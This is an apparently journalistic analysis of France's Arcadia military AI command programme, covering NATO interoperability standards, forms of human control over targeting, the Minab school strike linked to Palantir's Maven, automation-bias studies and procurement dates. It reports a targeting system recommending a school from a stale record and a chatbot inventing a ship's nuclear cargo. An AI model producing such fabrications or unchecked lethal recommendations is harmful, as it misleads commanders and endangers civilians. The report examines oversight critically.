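A telephone call shows the difference. If a French officer calls a Polish officer and they share no language, they can't understand each other even though the line works. If both speak English, the Polish officer may understand that there are tanks in a wood but still have no authority to fire on a foreign officer's word.

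NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), where Luzeaux works, says true interoperability requires at least the third level. Another nation or a NATO headquarters must be able to "understand, trust and act upon" the information, although officials and companies often use the word for much less.

### How Federated Mission Networking works

NATO Allied Command Transformation traces Federated Mission Networking (FMN), the framework that Justel invoked, to lessons from the Afghanistan Mission Network. That network linked the coalition's national networks in 2010, years into the war. FMN, which NATO's governing council approved in January 2015, is meant to let forces share information from the first day of an operation, without spending months building connections after they arrive.

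"Federated" means that each nation keeps its own equipment and connects it to a common network. According to a 2023 factsheet from NATO Allied Command Transformation, the members maintain the framework, a set of standards, specifications and templates that the commander of a particular mission uses to set up that mission's network. Wikipedia's *Federated Mission Networking* lists 40 members: the 32 NATO nations, seven other countries and NATO's own command structure.

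The members issue their specifications in numbered editions called spirals. NATO's catalogue of interoperability standards distinguishes spirals from standards and profiles. In text chat, for example, a standard defines how one program sends a message to another, but it usually leaves some features optional, so two programs can both follow it and still fail to exchange an attachment. A profile specifies which options to use. A spiral collects the profiles for chat, maps, unit positions and other services into one package that every nation can build to.

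A claim of FMN compliance therefore means little without the spiral number. NATO also has to update its own field equipment. In a market survey, the NCI Agency (2025), which buys the alliance's communications systems, asked nations and companies what they could supply to meet Spiral 5.

Certification should mean that the members have accepted test evidence that a specific version of a system provides specific services as a given spiral requires. Another factsheet from NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023) describes FMN as the mechanism for verifying national capabilities collectively, so a manufacturer's own tests are not enough. Much of the checking happens at NATO's annual interoperability exercise, CWIX. *CWIX 2026* (Sommer, 2026) reports that Switzerland, which isn't in NATO, had its systems checked for compliance there in June.

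This kind of certificate covers whether systems can connect and much of whether they interpret the data they exchange in the same way. It does not cover whether an AI model labels tanks correctly or whether the people receiving its output will trust it.

### One report, from a French post to a Polish one

Suppose a French drone films three armoured vehicles near the boundary between the French corps' own units and a Polish division. An analyst at the French command post confirms the detection at 10:04 local time, and Arcadia prepares a report for the Poles.

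The report must first leave the French network through a gateway, which checks its confidentiality label. Isode's *Data Centric Security and Federated Mission Networking* (2026), a paper from a company that sells military messaging software, names two NATO standards for such labels, STANAG 4774 and STANAG 4778. If the analyst leaves the label on "France only", the gateway stops the report. This failure is easy to miss because the vehicles appear on the French map, so the French staff may assume the Poles can see them too.

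Next, the link may be down, or the two systems may follow different spirals. If the spirals differ, the Polish software may reject the report, or accept it but drop any field it doesn't recognise. One such field could record whether a person had checked the AI's label. Without it, recipients can't tell a detection that an analyst confirmed from one that nobody checked.

The position and time can also arrive intact and still be wrong. If Arcadia sends a latitude of 52.30 degrees and the receiving software reads it as 52 degrees 30 minutes, the vehicles move north by

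(52.50 − 52.30) × 111 km ≈ 22 km

If the receiving system reads 10:04 as universal time when the sender meant French summer time, it will record the sighting as two hours later than it happened. Standards exist to prevent such mistakes, and mature systems rarely make them. The developers of a new system have to show that it avoids them for each type of message.

Duplicate reports are harder to handle. The French post may also send its report up to a NATO headquarters, whose Maven passes it down to the same Polish division. The Polish staff then receive two reports from two systems, which look like independent confirmation but come from one drone. The staff can spot the duplicate only if every system along the way, including Arcadia and Maven, keeps the original sighting's identifier instead of assigning a new one.

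Finally, someone has to act on the report. Polish guns may be in range, but the vehicles are on the French side of the boundary, and the two armies may have different rules on how certain they must be before firing. Calling the French post to check may take a few minutes, which is reasonable the first time, but if the Polish staff call about every report, they gain very little from the fast data link. Only joint practice is likely to solve this problem.

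### The dispute over Maven's compliance

In his June briefing, Justel said that the French had designed Arcadia to comply with FMN but that Maven had not integrated FMN's requirements. He added that several NATO countries, including France, had raised questions about working with the Palantir system.

Palantir and NATO both replied to Ruitenberg. Palantir said Maven was "compliant with the principles of FMN" and met two NATO data-security standards, which it called key building blocks of the framework. It also said it was working with NATO toward official certification. It didn't name the two standards, though the labelling standards that Isode describes would fit. Martin O'Donnell, a spokesman for SHAPE, NATO's operational headquarters, called Maven compatible. Col. David, who heads SHAPE's Maven team, said Maven was already integrated with more than ten NATO systems and that his team was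 "focused on securing final certification across all FMN milestones".

These statements can be partly reconciled. Maven's developer was still working toward certification, so Justel was right if he meant that Maven lacked full certification. He was probably wrong if he meant that Maven had integrated none of the requirements, since it had met at least two relevant standards and David's word "final" suggests that it had already passed some milestones. Justel's claim for Arcadia was also weaker than it sounded, because he stated only an intention to comply. In June, neither side pointed to a completed certification.

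David's ten integrations are evidence that Maven can connect to other systems, but not that it does so through the common standard, since engineers can build a translator for each pair of systems instead. That works well between Maven and NATO's other systems, because NATO controls both ends. It is less helpful to a country that arrives with its own software and wants to connect on the first day. FMN was meant for that case, and it is the one France cares about.

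Neither Maven's 22 June technical milestone nor its security clearance amounts to FMN certification. No such certification appears to have been publicly announced for either Maven or Arcadia.

France has another way to exchange data with its allies. According to *French 3rd Division Buys Systematic SitaWare Headquarters* (2026), a press release from the Danish firm Systematic, the French Army is introducing SitaWare, the command software that NATO bought for its land operations. Systematic says the 3rd Division used it to lead all ground forces in a NATO exercise in 2025. Luzeaux described the French forces' use of SitaWare as temporary. For now, Arcadia could pass its reports through SitaWare, which would make the French less dependent on Arcadia's own compliance. If Arcadia replaced SitaWare, it would have to exchange data with allies at least as well as SitaWare does.

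### The June exercise in Poland

France took Arcadia to the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX) in Bydgoszcz from 8 to 26 June 2026. More than 4,000 people ran more than 30,000 tests on over 600 capabilities, according to NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026). That is about 50 tests per capability, but since each interoperability test needs at least two systems, the average system would have taken part in about 100.

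At CWIX, engineers in connected tents send data between their systems, find out what breaks, repair it and try again. The centre calls this "try-fail-fix". Failures are expected, and taking part does not prove compliance. The type of test also matters. One Swiss project worked at three levels (observation, experimentation and verification), and only verification checks a system against a requirement. The Ministère des Armées called Arcadia's part an *expérimentation*, though French officials use that word for almost any trial.

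Justel had said only that France would test Arcadia "with allies". Neither he nor the ministry named the partner systems, the types of data or the spiral. They also didn't say whether Arcadia would exchange anything with Maven, although Palantir said it would welcome integrating the two. Arcadia probably exchanged unit positions, map overlays and messages, but this is a guess based on what CWIX normally covers.

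Rear Adm. Sébastien was due to present the results to the press on 9 July. No figures from that presentation seem to have become public, so the only firm official statement is that France "was able to test" the system. The lack of figures doesn't suggest that the trial went badly, since other participants' statements also lack detailed results. The EU's diplomatic service announced that it had sent its largest team so far (EEAS, 2026). The Swiss described their tests without giving scores and expect to spend months analysing their findings. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that some capabilities worked as intended and others had integration problems, but it doesn't name any.

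France could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing a short table showing the spiral, the number of tests passed on the final attempt, the countries involved and whether Maven was among the partners. This would not reveal how its staffs fight.

### Allied interest and the British project

Justel said that several European countries had expressed interest in Arcadia, and that France had organised demonstrations for NATO, which was also interested. The only country he named was Britain, which he said was building something similar.

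Other governments want to depend less on Palantir. Rommen reports that Derk Boswijk, the Dutch state secretary for defence, told parliament in June that a "fully fledged alternative" must be available within two years, which means by mid-2028. Arcadia will enter service at the end of 2027 at the earliest, so a six-month delay could rule it out. Denmark is reportedly looking for local solutions to replace a seven-year contract with Palantir. A country that wants a local product may not consider a French one much better, and Germany has roughly the same complaint about Arcadia.

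NATO itself may be the most important potential customer. Luzeaux told the inquiry that the alliance regards its Maven contract as an experiment, with one firm year and four optional ones that could take it to 2030. NATO is defining a permanent programme, called Situational Awareness for Multi-Domain Operations, whose specifications were still in draft in March, and Maven will have to compete for it. Luzeaux thought that Artemis.IA, the project underlying Arcadia, could meet some of NATO's needs. He knows both sides well, but he isn't neutral, because he ran the French agency that awarded the Artemis contracts. A competition with written requirements would give Arcadia a fairer chance than private expressions of interest. It would presumably also require FMN compliance.

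Britain is more likely to be a partner than a customer. Justel said that the British were also discussing how to connect their system to Maven. According to UNDEF, Col. Frédéric Vola, who heads planning and capability development in the French Army staff, said at the same briefing that the British concept was "well-established" but that "they don't yet have all the technological building blocks". Vola was assessing a competitor's system, and no British official was there to respond.

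The two officers probably meant the Digital Targeting Web, which is supposed to link British sensors, headquarters and weapons. The British government has promised it for 2027, about when France hopes to have Arcadia. The UK Ministry of Defence's *CWIX 2026* (2026) lists the project among those that would benefit from the exercise, where Britain doubled the number of capabilities it tested. British and French engineers were at the same site for three weeks with related projects, but it is not public whether they connected them.

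### Is it better for allies to share one system?

The argument for everyone using Maven is that headquarters using the same software do not have to translate between data formats, their officers can help each other without retraining, and they all get improvements at the same time.

But a shared system also spreads mistakes. If every headquarters uses the same recognition model and an enemy finds a decoy that the model misidentifies as a tank, the same false tank appears on every map. With two separately developed models, one may label the object a tank and the other a truck, which gives an analyst a reason to look again. A faulty update or a dispute with the supplier would also affect only one country.

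The price of variety is testing. If each of NATO's 32 members had its own system, there would be

32 × 31 ÷ 2 = 496 pairs

With a common standard, each country needs only one connection to the standard, so engineers don't have to write 496 translators. They still have to test each pair of systems, because two teams can read the same specification differently, and they have to retest when a new version comes out. If each of the 32 countries released a version every quarter and tested it with the other 31, they would run 32 × 4 × 31 = 3,968 rounds of testing a year. Checking 20 services in each round would bring the total to about 79,000 tests, more than twice the number run at CWIX in June. Five systems on the same schedule would need only 5 × 4 × 4 × 20 = 1,600.

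A handful of systems looks manageable, unlike one per country. Most allies are too small to build their own and would buy Maven, Arcadia or another system. Even with five systems, an annual exercise is too infrequent for software that changes every few months, so France would need a permanent test connection to its main partners, above all to NATO's Maven.

FMN compliance may also matter less than Justel assumed. Luzeaux warned the inquiry that successful products create their own standards, regardless of the official ones. FMN's specifications change slowly, and AI features such as confidence scores or suggested targets may be in Maven years before any FMN spiral covers them. If most allied staffs come to rely on those features, Arcadia could meet every FMN requirement and still give its users less information than their allies have.

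## What it means to leave the decision to the commander

Gen. Justel said in June that Berthier, the Army's language model, would assist staff officers while commanders kept the decisions. French officials describe military AI in general in similar terms, saying that the software proposes and a person decides. That description fits very different arrangements. An officer who spends an hour on the evidence for a target and one who clicks "approve" after ten seconds have both formally decided to attack it.

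The difference is minor for a fuel summary but matters a great deal for the "kill web" that would connect sensors to weapons, which Gen. Coquet described as part of Arcadia.

### Approval, veto and rules set in advance

A person can control such a system in three main ways. With approval, the system cannot attack until somebody says yes. If the software finds a rocket launcher and suggests a gun to hit it, the gun does not fire until an officer accepts that target. With a veto, the system acts unless somebody stops it. A warship's missile defences work this way in automatic mode, because the crew may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile. With rules set in advance, a commander fixes what the system may attack, where and for how long, and the system picks targets within those limits. A missile that searches a patch of sea for enemy ships works this way, since the commander decides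 before anyone knows which ship it will hit.

The three differ most when people are busy. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets an hour and an officer can properly examine 60. With approval, 40 targets wait. With a veto, those 40 go ahead unexamined. With rules set in advance, nobody examines any of the 100 individually, and the rules alone determine which go ahead.

Approval looks by far the safest here, but a commander who sees 40 targets waiting will be tempted to tell the officer to hurry up. If the officer then gets through all 100, the time for each falls from 60 seconds to 36, even though the written procedure hasn't changed.

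A person can also judge only what appears on the screen. If Berthier drafts three courses of action, the commander chooses among those three and may never learn that a fourth existed.

### French doctrine

In a 2019 speech Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. The ministry's defence ethics committee, an advisory body, made this position more specific in an April 2021 opinion. It rejected lethal weapons that could change their own rules of operation without a human, but accepted weapons with some autonomy, provided that commanders set the limits and stay in control.

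French doctrine allows people to control a machine through vetoes or rules set in advance, so a person doesn't have to approve every action. It excludes only machines that set their own rules. This is looser than "the AI proposes and the commander decides" suggests. The committee's two categories also cover only weapons, so software that just recommends targets to a headquarters fits neither, even though it may influence who gets killed.

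AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, has not publicly filled this gap. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told deputies in January 2025 that the agency works with the ethics committee but does not set the ministry's AI ethics. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025), he added that nobody in the ministry would agree to use a tool that command did not control. That is probably true, but it describes attitudes and leaves unclear which form of control he meant.

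AMIAD does have a role in testing. The Ministère des Armées' press kit from the same month, *L'IA enjeux de défense*, makes it responsible for designing policies on the performance, safety and reliability of AI, particularly in weapons and in accelerated decision-making. No such policy for Arcadia appears to be public. The legal question was still open in October 2026, when Thierry asked the agency's deputy technical director, Alain Droniou, whether the forces can use AI to conduct operations and still guarantee respect for humanitarian law.

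The press kit also promises that AI will let commanders decide faster than the adversary. Another Ministère des Armées page, *Defence AI*, includes the remark that what matters is "the quality and speed of decision-making". Quality and speed can conflict, and neither document explains which should take priority.

The Army, Navy and Air and Space Force do not seem to have published separate rules on human control, but the ministry's examples show that they use AI in different ways. On Army vehicles, a tool called DEMAIA detects enemy vehicles and alerts the crew. For an Army anti-drone gun, AMIAD is developing software that predicts where the drone will be and proposes an aiming point. In both cases a soldier can still look at the target himself. The Navy uses AI to sort underwater sounds and discard all but the useful ones before its acoustic analysts listen. Rondepierre's example from the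 air was AI in a missile's seeker, where nobody can approve anything in the last seconds of flight.

Rondepierre puts command software in a slower category, *l'IA en temps réfléchi*, roughly AI for situations that leave time to think. That description fits planning with Berthier, but it may not fit a kill web, which is designed to shorten the time available.

### What the law asks of whoever approves an attack

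The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that France joined in 2001. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Article 57 puts duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In outline, they must:

1. do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
2. choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
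3. refrain from an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage;
4. cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Article 52 adds that if there is doubt about whether a school or another normally civilian building has a military use, the attacker must presume that it does not.

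The word "feasible" is flexible. When France joined the treaty, it declared that the word means what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A battery under fire may have two minutes to check a target, but an army that chooses the day of its own opening attack has a much weaker excuse for lacking time.

None of this mentions AI or prescribes a form of control. But the duties fall on people, and an officer who accepts a target only because software ranked it highly has not verified it. The officer may rely on a colleague's check, as people in large headquarters always do, but the danger is that each person assumes someone else has checked the target when no one has.

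### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from Amnesty International's 156 to the "at least 175" that the International Commission of Jurists (2026) reported to the UN Human Rights Council.

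The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe they were, and that the admiral in charge of US Central Command told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. President Trump blamed Iran in March, then said in June that "mistakes are made". The US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

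How the school became a target is less certain, because the fullest account comes from anonymous officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account. American databases had listed the compound for years as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By 2017 new walls and entrances seem to have separated the school from the neighbouring base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. In 2026 staff entered the site into Maven with other candidate targets, and Maven recommended it for the first day.

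The same officials said some people at Central Command trusted the software too much. They expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. Civilian-harm specialists might have caught the error, but Central Command's team of them had shrunk from ten to one, and none reviewed the site.

CNN's sources described a somewhat different failure. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts are compatible if the alerts were in a program other than Maven, or if the people who ignored them were not the people who expected Maven to provide them. But the accounts imply different remedies. Better software might have saved the school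 if nobody got a warning, but if officers overrode one to keep to the schedule, they would probably have overridden further warnings too.

Palantir denies that its product was to blame. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. This may well be an accurate description of the contract, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that Maven malfunctioned. It seems to have worked as designed on a wrong record. Yet according to Torpey, Palantir added functions after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, so it was apparently possible to build the check that users had wrongly assumed was already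 there.

The role of language models is unclear too. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators looked at whether any AI model had contributed to the error. According to the article, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played, if any.

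The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had approved the Minab strike, and Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision. If they are right, the strike had the kind of control that French officials promise.

### Has anyone reached an official finding?

The UN mission has published a finding on the school strike, but the Pentagon has not. The mission concluded in September that the United States had broken its legal duty to take every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) summarizes the finding as recklessness. News reports disagree on which war crime the mission named. Lotz and Torpey describe an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes describes an attack directed at a civilian object. The mission is not a court, its standard of "reasonable grounds to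 believe" is lower than proof, and US officials did not answer its requests for information.

The Pentagon's report has been nearly complete for months, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Associated Press (2026) noted in July that more than 120 days had passed without a final accounting. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the findings were still unpublished on November 26, weeks after the elections. Until they are published, the claim that the review found "over-reliance on Maven" rests on the accounts of some insiders rather than an official conclusion.

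### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Spread evenly over the day, that is

86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 86.4 seconds per target

If ten reviewers divided the work and never took a break, each would have

86.4 × 10 = 864 seconds, or about 14 minutes, per target

The real number of reviewers is not public. Central Command's civilian-harm team once had ten people, who could have given each target 14 minutes. The one person left could have given each target 86 seconds.

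These figures measure the rate of strikes and don't show how long anyone spent checking each target. Staffs prepare the targets for an opening attack beforehand, sometimes over years, so an officer could have spent a week checking one target even though the day's strikes averaged one target every 86 seconds. Several "targets" may also be buildings in a single compound. Amnesty says guided weapons hit 12 structures in the base next to the school, and one careful review could have covered all of them. The first day's rate was also higher than average. The Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days works out to 342 a day, about a third of the first day's rate.

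The database record of the school shows that having time to check a target does not ensure that anyone checks it carefully. The error was in the database for about nine years, and nobody with authority over the target list seems to have looked. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, so someone who compared the record with a recent image could probably have found the mistake in well under 14 minutes.

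Still, the pace probably did harm. Bloomberg's sources said it left less time for further confirmation, and that work on target lists had gone from taking hours to taking minutes. Nobody had made the check in nine quiet years, and the time pressure made it even less likely that anyone would.

### Do people trust AI advice too much?

Experiments have found that people can trust AI advice too much or too little. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports the experiment closest to targeting. Its 558 participants saw a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants classified it from memory and heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to strike. The robot's opinion was random, yet when it disagreed, most people changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from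 about 70% to about 50%. However, the participants were students and online volunteers, and they could not look at the symbol again after hearing the robot, whereas an officer can usually reopen the file.

Trained professionals with the evidence in front of them also follow bad advice, if less often. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% and the others scored 85%, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The sample was small, but the result suggests that training may not solve the problem.

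Radiologists, by contrast, have given an AI's predictions too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that this was partly why 180 radiologists did no better on average with the predictions than without them. An air-defence crew that gave too little weight to a correct warning could lose its ship.

Experience with AI seems to affect whether people trust it too little or too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. A French staff that has had Arcadia for three months may be at the greatest risk of relying on it too much,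 though this is a guess because the participants were members of the public rather than officers.

The broadest evidence is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone (a small effect size of −0.23). The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were the better judges, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was. According to a 2024 Pentagon figure repeated by Air Force Times, analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, so the meta-analysis suggests that a human check on object recognition should be worth having. But none of the 106 experiments tested a staff that had to handle a thousand targets.

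### Fewer errors, or emptier approval?

The case that systems like Maven and Arcadia reduce error is stronger than the Minab strike suggests. People made the mistake in the target record, and people left the correction in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database. Command software is meant to combine scattered data, and a platform that had shown the analyst's 2019 remark next to the target record would have given the approving officer a reason to stop. Software also doesn't get tired, so it can check every target against a list of schools and hospitals at any hour. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir's new functions have already caught some anomalies.

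Critics answer that armies spend the time they save on more targets. An invented example shows how this can cancel the benefit. Suppose a headquarters used to strike 300 targets a day and got 2% of them wrong, and new software halves the error rate but lets it strike 1,000:

300 × 0.02 = 6 wrong targets a day

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 wrong targets a day

Each strike is now more accurate, but more civilians die. A supporter could reply that faster strikes shorten the war, which is possible but hard to show. The legal duty to verify applies to each attack, whatever the total number of deaths.

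Speed also weakens the officer's check, and the software's error rate does not measure this. A check is valuable because its errors are independent of the software's. An officer who has a few seconds and sees only Maven's summary has no independent information, so his approval adds almost nothing to Maven's recommendation. False information can also enter long before the approval. Torpey mentions an American special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship. A commander who ordered a boarding on that basis would have made the decision himself, but the error would still have been the chatbot's. This kind of failure is the most relevant to Berthier, which summarises information for people who then decide.

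The evidence so far suggests the software could reduce errors if commanders used some of the time it saves for checks. In Iran, they seem to have used most of it to handle more targets. No publicly known feature of Arcadia would make a French commander use the time differently.

### Which safeguards France has described

| Safeguard | Described in public | Still unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Justel said commanders decide, speaking of Berthier | Whether the kill web uses approval, a veto or rules set in advance |
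| Testing | AMIAD is to design policies on performance, safety and reliability | Whether Arcadia must pass a test, and with what error rate |
| Age of data | Nothing | Whether officers see when somebody last verified a target |
| Protected sites | Nothing | Who keeps the list of schools and hospitals, and how often |
| Records | Nothing | Whether the system stores what an officer saw and for how long |
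| Response to civilian harm | Nothing | Whether a grave error triggers a pause or an inquiry |

French officials may have settled some of these points in classified documents. Disclosing several of them would carry little risk, since an enemy gains nothing from learning that a target record shows its date.

Keeping the list of protected sites current is harder for Arcadia than for a system in one data centre. If a hub has lost its links for two days, its copy of the list is two days old and may omit a school that has since become a shelter. The hub could be set to stop proposing targets near such places until it reconnects, but this would make it less autonomous. Headquarters would have to decide whether to accept that before the links fail.

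American critics most want a pause after a serious error. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, criticizes the lack of a rule requiring the Pentagon to stop, submit to an independent audit and account publicly after grave civilian harm. Stopping everything mid-war would be a lot to ask of any army, but a narrower rule seems realistic. For instance, staff could be required to re-verify every target that rests on records of the same age, or from the same source, as those behind the error.

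Before a war, France could also test whether its officers catch bad targets when they are asked to approve them. In an exercise on the scale of Orion 26, the organisers could hide 20 bad targets among 400, such as a school still labelled as a military site, and count how many the staff reject when they review 20 targets an hour and then 100. If the staff caught 18 at the slower pace and six at the faster one, the Army would know roughly how fast it could let the system run.

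## What "available" means: tests, contracts, money and dates

In 2026, French officials and reporters gave dates for Arcadia ranging from "within a few months" to the end of 2027 at the earliest. The dates are hard to compare because "available" can mean anything from a prototype in a tent to software in every headquarters.

### From a demonstration to general service

A demonstration is the easiest stage to reach. The developers run the software themselves, usually on data they have prepared. The audience learns that a function exists. An exercise is a harder test because soldiers use a prototype with late and messy data. But the developers' engineers are usually nearby, and if the software crashes, the staff can go back to their old tools.

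Arcadia becomes part of a headquarters' own equipment only once the staff have trained on it, someone can repair it at any hour, and the unit would take it to war. Before that, for a large programme, the DGA normally checks that the equipment meets its specification, and the service that will use it then decides whether it is ready for operations. General service comes later, when every headquarters that needs the system has it and the forces can retire the software it replaces.

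Years can pass between the first equipped headquarters and general service. Suppose that 40 command posts need Arcadia and that the Army can install it and train the staff at two of them a month. The work would take

40 ÷ 2 = 20 months

If the rollout began at the end of 2027, the last command post would get Arcadia in August 2029. A minister could truthfully say in January 2028 that Arcadia was in service, even though most of the Army did not yet have it.

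### Where the dates belong

| When | Statement | Most likely stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Desmeulles: the system could be ready within a few months | Prototype that a headquarters can try |
| April 2026 | Desmeulles: exercises could include it in September 2027 | Late prototype or early version in an exercise |
| June 2026 | Justel: France has organised demonstrations for NATO | Demonstration |
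| June 2026 | Justel: the Army has already tried it in two exercises | Prototype in an exercise |
| October 2026 | Lausson: no entry into service before the end of 2027 | First equipped headquarters |

A large exercise in September 2027 fits well with entry into service at the end of that year, because an army would want to find the remaining faults shortly before it starts relying on a new command system. But three months is only about one of the 90-day cycles in which developers improved the early Maven, so a serious fault found in September would probably delay entry into service until 2028.

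"Within a few months", in Ruitenberg's paraphrase, is harder to interpret. If Desmeulles meant a prototype, the promise was very easy to keep, since by Justel's account the Army tried one during the exercise in which Desmeulles was speaking. If he meant a version that his corps would use every day, nearly eight months have passed without a public sign that it arrived, so the date has probably slipped. The promise conflicts with the later date only if he meant full entry into service, which seems unlikely.

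Lausson reported in October that entry into service would come no earlier than the end of 2027, but that date is not a commitment. The French phrase, *mise en service*, doesn't specify how many headquarters would have the system by then.

The Army plans to have a division ready in 2027 and a corps by 2030. If Arcadia arrives at the end of 2027 or later, the division will probably have to start with the command software the Army already owns. The corps is more likely to have Arcadia in time, because even on the invented schedule above, the system would reach the last command post a few months before 2030.

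### What happened at Dacian Fall

Dacian Fall is a NATO exercise in Romania, where France leads a multinational battle group. Justel did not say which year he meant, but he most likely meant the autumn 2025 edition. About 5,000 troops from ten countries took part, and France used the exercise to practise expanding its battle group into a brigade.

Such an exercise suits a trial of Arcadia because a brigade headquarters far from France has to work over long links and with allied units. The trial can show whether a server in the field helps when the connection home is poor. But it involves only one fairly small headquarters, so it can't show how Arcadia performs when a corps and several divisions all change the same data.

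In the text that UNDEF reposted, Justel named the exercise and said that the Army had tested Arcadia there. He did not describe the tasks, say how many people used the system or report the result.

### What happened at Orion 26

Orion 26 was much larger. According to Ebbutt, it ran in four phases from October 2025 to the end of April 2026. Staffs planned a campaign under time pressure until January, with NATO and an imaginary host country. Live activity began in early February. The simulated corps battle took place in April, followed the same month by the live phase with 12,500 troops, which included river crossings.

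Justel did not say in which phase the Army used Arcadia. In the planning phase, it might have helped officers search documents and draft options, and they would have had days to correct a mistake. In the simulated battle, it would have had to keep up with five divisions, so success there would be much better evidence that Arcadia can do Maven's job.

The exercise also changed many things at once. Desmeulles was using his full mobile command structure for the first time. He called the exercise the first tactical deployment of NATO command networks, which usually stay in fixed buildings. French and NATO chains of command also ran in parallel so that the staff could find out where they interfered with each other. If the staff worked faster than in an earlier exercise, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from Arcadia.

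The measurements reporters got from Orion concern the command post. A captain in the signals regiment told Defense News that setting up the forward post under cover takes about 20 minutes, or two hours with better camouflage and a defended perimeter. No comparable figure for Arcadia seems to have come out of either exercise, such as how often it failed or how long a staff took to produce a plan with it.

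Justel also did not name an outside evaluator. The Army worked out Arcadia's uses with the companies, supplied the soldiers who tried it and told the press about the trial. The public evidence for both trials therefore comes from an organisation that wants the system to succeed. This arrangement is not improper at the prototype stage, when the aim is to find faults.

The repeated trials are still decent evidence that a working prototype exists, but almost no evidence of how good it is. The June exercise in Poland was at least Arcadia's third trial, and an army that had found the prototype useless would probably not have taken it to a meeting of NATO's engineers.

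### Thales and HexaForce

A prototype doesn't settle who will build the final system. La Lettre reported in October that Thales was "loudly" claiming its place in Arcadia while its competitors were quieter, and that the armed forces wanted to open up the programme.

Thales's most visible product for the competition is HexaForce, a command system that it unveiled in mid-September 2026, about two weeks before the armed forces presented Arcadia to journalists. *Thales lance HexaForce, remarquable système d'IA militaire* (Boero, 2026) describes it as designed for NATO and its allies. It is probably the contender that, according to La Lettre, Thales built in five months. The company's product page, *HexaForce*, claims more than 20 years of operational experience with the French forces and NATO. Both claims can be true if Thales assembled HexaForce from older products and added AI to them, which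 would also explain how it was built so quickly.

In a brochure from June, Thales (2026) lists several things that HexaForce does:

- It analyses the terrain in seconds instead of several hours.
- It assembles situation reports on demand, which saves officers from copying figures between spreadsheets.
- It translates orders and reports from one message standard to another, for allies who use different command software.
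- It hosts applications that customers and other companies have written, and gives them access to the source data.

These functions are useful and address real complaints from headquarters staff. The brochure's headline claim of a tenfold gain in "command efficiency" is much weaker, because the brochure doesn't define efficiency. If it means the time a staff needs to produce a plan, the claim has the same problem as Comand AI's fourfold claim, because faster terrain analysis shortens only one step.

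The product page matches Justel's description of Arcadia almost point by point. HexaForce has distributed data that stays usable when communications are poor, an open and modular design, and support for NATO standards. It also labels data for security and grants access according to each user's attributes. A sensible bidder would emphasise what the customer has asked for, but the influence may have run in both directions. The company's press release, *Thales Unveils HexaForce* (2026), says Thales designed the architecture with armed forces.

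According to the same release, Thales "successfully tested" HexaForce at CWIX, the NATO exercise in June where France also tried Arcadia. It is unclear how the two trials were related. Thales may have brought a separate product, as companies often do, or HexaForce may have been part of what the ministry called Arcadia. If it was part of Arcadia, Thales would start the competition with its software already in the prototype, and a rival would have to persuade the forces to replace working software.

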